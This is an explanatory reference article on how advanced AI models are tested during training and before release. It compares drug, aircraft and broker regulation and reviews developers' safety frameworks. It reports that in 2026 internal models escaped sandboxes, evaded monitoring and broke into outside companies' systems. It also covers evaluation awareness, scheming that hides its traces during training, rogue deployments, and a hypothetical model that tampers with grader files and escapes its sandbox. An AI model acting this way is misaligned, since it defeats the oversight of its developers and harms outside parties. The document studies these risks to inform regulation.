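# Testing advanced AI during training and before release: how testing regimes are designed and what makes them last

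## What a testing regime for advanced AI has to decide

A testing regime for advanced AI is a standing arrangement for testing models at set points (during training, before the developer uses the model internally, and before public release), in which the results have definite consequences. These regimes mainly cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though laws define the term differently. Some regimes are set out in statute, some only in a company's own policy, and several are still drafts. All of them have to fit the way developers build models, which takes months and produces many usable versions along the way.

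### The life of a model

Training begins with pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. What it learns is stored in its weights, the long list of numbers that makes up the model, so anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. Developers track progress through the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is a good forecast of a model's strength at the end of pre-training.

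Post-training follows, and much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Kaplan writes that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. They can also pick up unwanted habits that a grader happens to reward.

Throughout training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Each one is a working model that somebody can test or use on its own. Internal use means use inside the company that made the model, for instance in AI research. It can start long before release, which means making the model available to anyone outside the company. After release, developers retrain models on new data and connect them to new tools, and outsiders modify them too. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an essay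 by David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, cites research in which a little extra training, for perhaps 200 dollars, removed a model's safety mechanisms. A test result therefore applies to one version of a model in one set-up.

### What testers look for, and the access they need

Capability tests measure the most a model can do, such as finding flaws in software or guiding a novice towards a pathogen. A low score may mean that the model lacks the skill, that it refused, or that the testers asked badly. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability, so that a low score reflects inability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that this is hard to do through the public interface, where refusals and filters hide what the model can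 do and usage limits keep testers from running enough trials for a statistically reliable result. Testers can elicit more from a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and more still if they can train it further on their own data.

To test safeguards, by contrast, testers need the system as users will meet it, because the aim is to learn whether its refusals, filters and monitors hold up against someone determined to beat them. An ordinary interface is enough to start with, though testers working with the developer get further in their attacks if they can see what each filter decided and why.

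Tests can also examine the model's own conduct, such as whether, without being asked, it deceives people, gathers resources it doesn't need or resists being shut down. But a model may behave differently if it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, a company that studies deception by AI systems, warns that a model with both this awareness and a capacity for deception could look harmless in tests and act differently in use. To address this, it proposes giving testers access to the model's weights, or at least to tools that let them read and alter the activity inside the network while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

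Even that may not be enough if testers see only the finished model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) discusses scheming, which the company defines as a model covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Signs of scheming might appear midway through post-training and then become hard to see, because the model no longer spells out its reasoning or because further training has removed the visible traces. To catch them, testers would need to test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the training data and tasks, and see a log of what the developer changed each time something looked wrong. There is some evidence that the relevant traits change during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements on OpenAI's model o3, in which remarks showing that the model suspected a test rose from 2% to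 over 20% during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research acknowledges that it is only guessing that scheming would be easier to spot midway through, because nobody has yet caught a scheming model in the wild and so nobody knows quite what to look for.

Developers can give outsiders much of this access without exposing the secrets they worry about. In the January 2026 paper on external access, Charnock and colleagues class helpful-only versions, intermediate checkpoints and the model's written-out reasoning as "black-box" access, the shallowest kind, because a developer can offer all of them through an interface without showing anyone the network's insides. Time is often scarcer than access. Under the European Union's code of practice, testers should get at least 20 business days for most evaluations, but outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. That is long enough to run tests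 they already have, but seldom long enough to build new ones or repeat those that broke.

### Two kinds of threshold

Nobody can test every model thoroughly, so a regime needs rules for which models to test and which results count as dangerous. A compute threshold applies once training has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations, and a capability threshold applies once a model can perform a specified dangerous task.

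Training compute is only a proxy for danger, and Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that tying the rules to capabilities would be more direct. But governments often learn what a model can do only after training, or even after release, whereas companies plan large training runs well ahead and can report them. A compute threshold also spares small developers, whose training runs fall far below it. This argument assumes, as Belfield acknowledges, that capability will keep rising with compute. If better algorithms deliver the same abilities with less compute, dangerous models fall below the threshold.

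A capability threshold tracks danger directly, but it is only as reliable as the tests. If testers don't draw out a model's full abilities, the model can cross the threshold unnoticed. It makes sense to use both kinds of threshold, with compute used to select which models to test and capability used to decide what happens to them afterwards.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different measure, pre-training loss, which developers could compare with one another and build shared safety standards on (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). As Kaplan summarises the plan, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would cross a limit only once its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached an agreed milestone. Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects better algorithms as well as bigger machines, but it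 doesn't reflect anything that happens in reinforcement learning.

### Why a gate at release comes late

A gate is a point in training or use that a model may move beyond only after specified tests. A single gate before sale makes sense for cars and toys because the danger falls mainly on the customer. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous abilities, explains why this reasoning fails for a powerful model. Before the model is released, thieves can copy its weights and employees can misuse it. A company can end misuse through its public interface by withdrawing a released model from it, but the risk of theft lasts as long as the weights exist, so training is harder to undo than release.

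In 2026 internal models also did damage by themselves. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe how in July models at OpenAI broke out of a sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain them, evaded the company's monitoring and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own internal models had got into the systems of three organisations, and in August a similar break-in by a model at Meta was reported. All these models reached outside systems without being released, and they all did so during tests. A regime that requires testing before release can therefore create a hazard itself if the tests are badly contained.

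METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) draws on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected this limit to weaken within months.

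An internal model can also help make the next one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that developers increasingly use AI systems to build their successors. If a flawed model writes training code or grades a new model's answers, its flaws may pass into the new model before it reaches any testing gate.

A good objection to testing unfinished models is that an early checkpoint is a poor guide to the finished model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pre-training losses but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, so testers who had examined both models straight after pre-training might have found them similar. Early tests also take staff time, and a reassuring result could do harm if people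 kept relying on it.

The objection holds for early passes, and a pass at the end of pre-training should expire once the model has learned much more. Early failures remain informative, because a half-trained model that can already do something dangerous will probably still be able to do it when finished. Mid-training tests of conduct serve a different purpose. They give evidence about what the training is rewarding, which the finished model may no longer show. Apollo Research notes that mid-training tests can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release as tests of the final version do.

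### Where the idea came from, and five questions

The proposal to test during training goes back at least to May 2023, when Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper led from Google DeepMind with co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic. They suggested that developers study smaller models before a big run, test at regular intervals during it, and delay or pause the run if the results were bad enough. They also advised companies not to promise customers or investors a model by a fixed date. In a mature system, they added, a risky run might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator to go ahead.

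In September 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* that AI developers commit to specifying which dangerous capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, which protections they relied on, which tests would give early warning, how they would respond if a model crossed a limit, and how others could verify their compliance. METR expected voluntary commitments to fall short and described them as practice for regulation.

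Most of those headings survive in the five questions that this reference puts to every regime:

1. Who tests? A developer's own staff know the model best and have the deepest access, but they work for the company that wants to ship it. An outside auditor, meaning a private body independent of the developer, or a government institute has less to gain from a pass and usually sees less.
2. When do they test? The choice runs from before training starts to long after release.
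3. What result triggers action? Unless someone writes the limit down in advance, people will argue about every bad score after the fact.
4. Who may order what action? A tester who can only advise is in a very different position from an authority that can stop a training run.
5. What keeps the regime in being? Companies can rewrite their policies and governments can repeal their orders. In METR's 2026 pilot, any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public hearing of it.

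### One model, four gates

Suppose a company called Larkfield is building a model called Heron. Larkfield has agreed to four gates in 2027. Every two weeks from mid-May, it also runs a fixed set of conduct tests, supplied by an outside auditor, on a new checkpoint.

| Date | What Heron may do after passing | Tests beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Begin pre-training | Tests on small trial models; a forecast for the full-size one; a check on the security of the weights | Pass |
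| 3 May | Begin large-scale reinforcement learning | Capability tests on the pre-trained checkpoint; review of a sample of training tasks | Pass |
| 12 July | Work for staff and as an agent inside Larkfield | Capability tests on a helpful-only version; conduct tests; escape attempts from a sandbox | Fail |
| 1 October | Go on sale | At least 20 business days of outside testing, including attacks on the safeguards | Not reached |

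The written limit for July is that no run may escape the inner sandbox. Three of the 40 runs escape it, but a second barrier stops them.

Larkfield could begin by finding out why Heron started to reason about getting round its restrictions. The fortnightly tests show that this began between 14 and 28 June, so the auditor asks only for the training tasks from those two weeks, the kind of narrow slice Apollo Research recommends for first attempts. Suppose these turn out to include a batch of coding tasks that Heron could "solve" by tampering with the grader's files. Larkfield can go back to the 14 June checkpoint, repair the tasks and train again, which moves the July gate to about 9 August and the release to the end of October.

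The developer has quicker choices. It could let a few researchers use Heron with no internet connection and a monitor on every action, though this relies on the kind of containment Heron has just beaten. It could drop Heron and train a weaker model. It could stop the work altogether and warn its rivals. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that rivals would then pause related research too, until everyone had adequate precautions in place. Or the developer could continue and disclose the risk. METR's 2023 text allowed this if rivals posed an unacceptable danger and the developer had exhausted other ways to prevent it, provided it told its staff, its board and the government that its scaling was no longer safe.

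Shevlane and colleagues warned against changes that improve the score without fixing the underlying fault. Training Heron on examples of good behaviour in sandboxes until it passes would be a tempting change of this kind. After a few rounds of it, a pass in August would be weak evidence of how Heron behaves elsewhere. Only someone with Larkfield's log of changes, and some tests that Larkfield had never seen, could tell whether the fault had been fixed.

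Which of these happens depends on who has the authority to choose. If the auditor can only advise under its contract, Larkfield's managers decide, and they are working toward a release date. If a regulator controls only release, it can keep Heron from customers in October, but Larkfield may use Heron in July to help develop its successor.

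## How medicines, aircraft and stockbrokers are regulated

In the United States, a drug company must ask the government before trying a new compound on people, and the government can halt the trial at any time. An auditor who can only advise Larkfield has no such power, which is one reason people who want testing rules for AI keep returning to older regulators. They mostly cite three American ones: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for medicines, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aircraft, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) for brokers, the firms that trade securities for customers. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system in October 2026. Google DeepMind's chief executive had proposed a body modelled on FINRA in July.

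| | Medicines | Aircraft | Brokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | The maker runs the trials; the FDA reviews the data | The maker, with some of its own engineers acting for the FAA | FINRA's examiners |
| When? | Before human trials, during them, and after approval | Throughout design, and in service | When a firm joins, then at intervals |
| What triggers action? | Unreasonable risk to volunteers; weak evidence of safety or benefit | A design that misses a written standard; a dangerous fault in service | A breach of the rulebook |
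| Who may order what? | The FDA can halt a trial or refuse approval | The FAA can refuse a certificate or ground a fleet | FINRA can fine or expel a firm, subject to government review |
| What keeps it in being? | Statute, company fees, and firms' need for the next approval | Statute, and airlines' need for certified planes | Statute, members' fees and compulsory membership |

### Medicines

At first, the FDA could not block a medicine from going on sale. Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, makers did not have to submit anything before sale, and officials who wanted a product off the market had to prove that its label was false. A 1912 amendment also let them act against false claims of a cure, but only if they proved that the seller meant to defraud. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) gives the example of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed that a former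 shirt salesman promoted for diabetes. The government showed the court death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found for the salesman.

A bill to replace the 1906 law reached the Senate in 1933 and stalled. Then in 1937 a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. No law required the company to test the mixture for toxicity. It killed 107 people, many of them children, according to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*, or 105 according to *Elixirs, diluents*, a history of the episode. In 1938 Congress passed a new law that required makers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it. But if the FDA did not act on an application in time, the drug was approved automatically.

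That default ended in 1962. Thalidomide, a German sleeping pill, had caused birth defects in thousands of babies in western Europe, and newspapers reported that Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had kept it off the American market. Congress could also draw on hearings that Senator Estes Kefauver had already held on drug prices and the poor evidence behind many drugs. Its amendments required makers to prove effectiveness through well-controlled studies and barred the sale of any new drug until the FDA had explicitly approved it. In 1966 the agency commissioned a review of 4,000 drugs it had approved since 1938 on safety alone.

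Today a company must file an Investigational New Drug application before it starts human trials. The application contains animal and toxicity data, manufacturing information and the trial plan. FDA reviewers then have 30 days to allow the trial or impose a "clinical hold", which delays or stops it, according to *Step 3*, the agency's guide to clinical research. Holds are rare because reviewers usually send comments and the company improves the plan. The table compares the later steps with their nearest equivalents for an AI model.

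| Step for a medicine | Scale and purpose | Nearest step for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for human trials | 30-day review of animal data | Gate before a large training run, using tests on small trial models |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 people, several months; side effects and dose; about 70% of drugs go on | Tests on checkpoints during training |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients, up to two years; first signs of benefit, more on safety; about 33% go on | Tests before internal use |
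| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients, one to four years; benefit and rarer side effects; 25 to 30% go on | Extended outside testing of the finished model |
| Approval | FDA reviews the whole file, normally with two large controlled trials | Gate at release |
| Phase 4 | Several thousand patients, after approval | Monitoring after release |

On these figures, only six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter phase 1 get through phase 3. Most failures happen before the FDA has to decide whether the drugs can be sold, which is a fair argument for testing AI models early.

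Drug trials are an imperfect analogy for testing AI during training. A drug stays the same molecule from phase 1 to phase 3 while the number of people taking it grows, but an AI model changes during training, so a pass on an early test should expire. The clinical hold, which lets the FDA stop a trial, carries over best. Companies tell the FDA about new trial plans and serious side effects, but they don't need a new permit between phases. A regulator with the same power over a training run could halt it after a bad checkpoint without having to approve every checkpoint.

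For decades the FDA was slow to review new drugs, and in 1992 Congress made drug companies pay for faster reviews. In return, the FDA accepted deadlines, such as ten months for new drug applications by 2002, and increased its reviewing staff by 60%. Congress renewed the arrangement in 1997 and again in 2002, for five years. The fees give the agency a steadier income than yearly budgets would, and give the companies a regular chance to bargain with it over the speed of reviews.

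### Could an FDA for AI work?

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) use the term "approval regulation" for the FDA model that AI regulators might copy. Under this model, a regulator requires a firm to run tests before its next step, such as selling a product, and uses the data to decide whether the firm may take that step. A duty to report test results, like the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, doesn't include that decision. Carpenter and Ezell argue that the testing requirement and the approval decision strengthen each other. The regulator usually sets a higher bar than the firm would, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a rich one has reason to behave well towards the regulator that will judge its next application.

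For medicines, they find, this rests on six conditions:

1. The regulator can identify the product, a molecule.
2. It can identify the firms.
3. Tests exist for the main ways in which drugs do harm, such as liver damage, and statisticians can put probabilities on them.
4. Officials can see whether a firm has run a test.
5. They can see that a firm is developing a drug, partly because insurers won't pay for unlisted ones.
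6. The industry has few enough firms to supervise, and doctors and other professions help to enforce the rules.

Nearly all of these are hard to apply to AI. Models keep changing after release, and it is unclear which changes create a new product that needs its own approval. Regulators can pool data from thousands of patients who take the same pill, but it is unclear how far evidence about one version of a model applies to the next. An unreleased model can also do harm if thieves steal its weights and use them, whereas a failed drug left on a shelf is harmless. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should come before a large training run, or even before a company operates a large data centre.

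Tests of AI are also limited because regulators may be able to list possible harms without knowing how likely they are, and because there are some harms that nobody has imagined yet. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, with the stress tests that regulators ran on American mortgage institutions before 2008. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. Evaluation awareness, in which a model detects that it is being tested, makes test results even less reliable.

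Supervision of AI is also limited. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing on that scale exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles to make firms finish their tests once a drug is on sale. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed 26. AI developers could also work without reporting it or move to a country with looser rules.

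Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation of frontier AI may not exist yet. The greatest obstacles they name are enforcing the rules on testing and development, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. But they insist that these obstacles don't make it impossible. If training a frontier model stays expensive, a handful of firms will dominate, and the companies that rent out computing power will notice the large training runs. More efficient algorithms would undermine both points, as they undermine compute thresholds. Meanwhile, regulators could learn what to measure from registration, reporting duties and incident reports. Countries with lax rules also don't always lower standards elsewhere. European drug regulation was long looser than American regulation, but it moved towards the American model.

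The main reply to Carpenter and Ezell's objections comes from their own history of the FDA. The agency acquired a veto in 1938, when the science of clinical trials was still young, and the tests improved under it. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report in favour of approval regulation for frontier AI, argues similarly and sets out preparations that governments should make before applying it. A veto limited to a few very large training runs, with a deadline for the regulator to decide, would be closer to the FDA's 1938 powers than to its current ones. Carpenter and Ezell themselves raise the weakness of developing regulation in stages. Drug law advanced after disasters that killed a hundred people or injured thousands, but the worst harms from AI might leave no chance to write the next law.

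### Aircraft

Before airlines can fly a new aircraft design, its manufacturer needs a type certificate from the FAA, which certifies that the design meets written airworthiness standards. The manufacturer and the FAA agree early on how the company will show that it meets each standard, and analysis, ground tests and test flights follow over several years. The FAA therefore checks the aircraft while it is still being designed, much as testing during training would check an AI model while it is still being developed.

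The FAA has far too few engineers to do every check itself, so the law lets it delegate. From 2009, Boeing chose which of its own employees would examine its designs on the FAA's behalf.

On 8 March 2017 the FAA certified the first model in the 737 MAX family. *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), a House Transportation Committee report, notes that the plane was the twelfth derivative of the 737. Boeing therefore needed only an amended certificate, for which the review concentrates on what has changed. One change was software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases the sensor had given false readings and the pilots could not overcome the software.

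Years earlier, a test pilot in a Boeing simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees with delegated authority knew this and did not tell the FAA. The committee's Democratic majority blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and lack of openness, and also found "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (House Transportation Committee, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and a "culture of concealment" among the report's five main factors.

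The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 let the FAA keep delegating approvals to aircraft makers but changed the terms. The FAA must approve the employees a maker picks to act on the agency's behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face penalties. Makers must disclose any system that can take over flight controls without a pilot's command. Before the FAA delegates approval of a critical new feature, it must check the assumptions about how pilots will react.

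Delegation failed at the FAA even though the agency had decades of accident records and detailed standards. An AI regulator would have neither and would depend even more on the developers' staff, which is an obvious objection to copying the arrangement. But that dependence is arguably unavoidable while the expertise sits inside the companies, so it would make sense to start with the 2020 terms instead of the 2009 ones. At Larkfield, a regulator would then approve the employees who run the July tests, and the law would require those employees to report the three escapes. A second difference is that regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within days of the second crash, whereas nobody can take a stolen copy of a model out of use, and I know of no comparable reply to that.

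### Brokers

FINRA is a private, not-for-profit body that supervises American brokerage firms under federal law. FINRA's *2026 Industry Snapshot* (2026) explains that its funding comes mainly from fees the firms pay. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and disciplines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator, oversees FINRA and approves its rules. A firm that deals with the public generally has to be a member, so expulsion can put it out of business.

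Advocates see several advantages in supervised self-regulation for AI. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* points out that an industry-funded body can pay market wages, which government salary rules prevent agencies from doing. The law scholar Frazier, whose paper is summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), adds that government rulemaking is slow and that other countries might accept an independent evaluator more readily than an American agency. But Frazier also warns that supervised self-regulation has a record of recurring failures and faces constitutional barriers. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Antitrust law is another constraint, because rivals who agree on common rules may look like a cartel.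 *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats this as the central constraint.

The main objection is regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control the authority that supervises it. This can happen without bribery, because regulators depend on firms for information, hire from them and may hope to work for them later. Capture can also produce strict rules, because established firms gain from rules that keep competitors out. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in the Michigan newspaper The Alpena News, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which never approved a new major airline in 40 years. The Heritage Foundation (2017) blames FINRA's rules for much of the decline in small brokers, though it also considers FINRA largely unaccountable to the industry.

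FINRA's safeguard against capture by the industry has been a board with more public members than industry members, according to FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024). It may lose that safeguard, which followed a 1996 enforcement action against its predecessor. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), a blog post from November, reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to allow an industry majority.

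*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model* responds that every scheme risks capture, including the present one, in which AI companies lobby in private. That is true, but it doesn't justify letting the companies fund the standards that bind them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare such funding to the way issuers of securities paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. They would fund the work of defining "safe" entirely from outside the industry and spend the companies' contributions on shared testing equipment.

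FINRA can demand a member's records, but outside testers of AI models see only what each company chooses to show them, under a confidentiality agreement and one release at a time. Unless a law gave it a right of access, a FINRA for AI could examine Heron's checkpoints only if Larkfield agreed, whoever sat on its board.

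## Developers' own rules for testing during training

No law required Larkfield's four gates, and developers also set most of the gates that real models pass today. They describe these gates in safety frameworks, published policies of the kind METR proposed in September 2023. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy the same month. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, other developers promised governments that they would publish frameworks too, and that they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks within the limits they had set. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had kept the promise to publish and six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments.

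### The fourfold rule

Anthropic's first policy required the company to test a model whenever its effective compute had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from post-training. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms as well as more computation. If a developer triples its compute and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.

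The policy also called for a sixfold buffer, meaning that the tests should trigger a warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. If an ability becomes dangerous at 60 units, for example, the warning should come at 10. If a model passes at just under 10, Anthropic tests it again at just under 40, before it can reach the dangerous level.

This works only if abilities grow smoothly with effective compute and testers can tell how far off a danger is. Anthropic found that it couldn't confidently judge the distance. A review from October 2024, kept on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), lists four lapses in the policy's first year. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late and had changed some tests without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best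 answer, and the tests in one field were not designed to establish the buffer. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had put anyone at much risk, which seems right for the models of 2024. But in three of the four cases, it responded partly by changing or clarifying the rule.

Under the early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that reached a capability threshold needed a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, includes filters against requests for help with biological weapons and stronger protection for the model's weights. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with that promise.

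| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months; a pause if safeguards aren't ready |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Six months instead of three; a reasoned case that a model is far from each threshold, in place of tests fixed in advance; a new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current one |
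| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unconditional promise to pause; regular Risk Reports and public safety goals instead |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | Two redefinitions of the AI research threshold; more say for Anthropic's trust over outside review |

Some of these changes made the policy stricter, but in general they moved it away from rules that an outsider could check using dates and simple arithmetic.

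### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a collective action problem as the reason for withdrawing the promise. The danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one company paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for, which means it withdrew the promise before having to act on it.

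Anthropic now lists its own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. It promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe. The first condition will rarely be met. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that American frontier companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Even when the condition is met, the duty to delay ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

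Stelling and colleagues had already warned about frameworks that measure risk against competitors, because every company can then cite the others to justify relaxing its standards. That criticism applies more to the new policy than to the one they scored. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must both approve going ahead if the case for it rests largely on what rivals are doing. Otherwise the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision and inform the board and the trust afterwards. The same two people propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust.

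Anthropic deserves some credit for its honesty here, because a company that expects to break a promise does less harm by withdrawing it openly than by keeping it on paper. The new policy also requires Anthropic to admit when its models pose serious risks in absolute terms, and its public goals have led to some work. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by Anthropic's own assessment, it met this goal in October, almost three months early.

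Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy no longer contains the fourfold rule for testing during training. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. If it decides between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days, but it can use the model in the meantime. The policy also sets no minimum period of testing before internal use, although Anthropic does have a review process for that stage, which its August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses. Under rules like these, Larkfield could start using Heron internally on 12 July and publish its analysis in August.

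### A threshold met in November 2026

One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research. A company meets it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in that year.

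On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the successive drafts of that filing. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. Anthropic based the November determination on what it expects from future models, so it could also write, a day earlier, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by July.

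Counting expectations is sensible because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But the forecasts are not public, so outsiders know the conclusion but can't see the evidence for it. Zinner also found no announcement of the conclusion in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, and investors learned of it through a document that securities law required.

Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, to comprehensive logs of its AI development that other AI systems search for problems, and to outside review of its Risk Reports, but it does not by itself halt development. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic had also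 paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei described the training delay as voluntary and not a response to any incident. The 2023 policy would have required Anthropic to pause if safeguards were missing, but in 2026 pausing was a management decision, and management can decide differently next time.

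### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, requires safeguards at two levels of ability. A model with "High" ability in biology, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. The strictest rules therefore cover internal use only at the Critical level. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

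Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, set a goal of testing models at every sixfold rise in effective compute, a wider interval than Anthropic's. Its September 2025 revision relies on "early warning" tests, which should flag a model before it reaches a critical level of ability. The company then reviews the case for safety before release, and the revision extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that are very good at AI research. On paper, this places more control on internal activity than Anthropic's duty to publish an analysis within 30 days. It is less clear who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind 12% for governance, against 35% for OpenAI and 49% for Anthropic, and noted that it relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

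### Scoring the frameworks

Those marks come from the most detailed comparison of the frameworks so far. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100%, then weighted the resulting 780 scores by importance. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others checked it for consistency.

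| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
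| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
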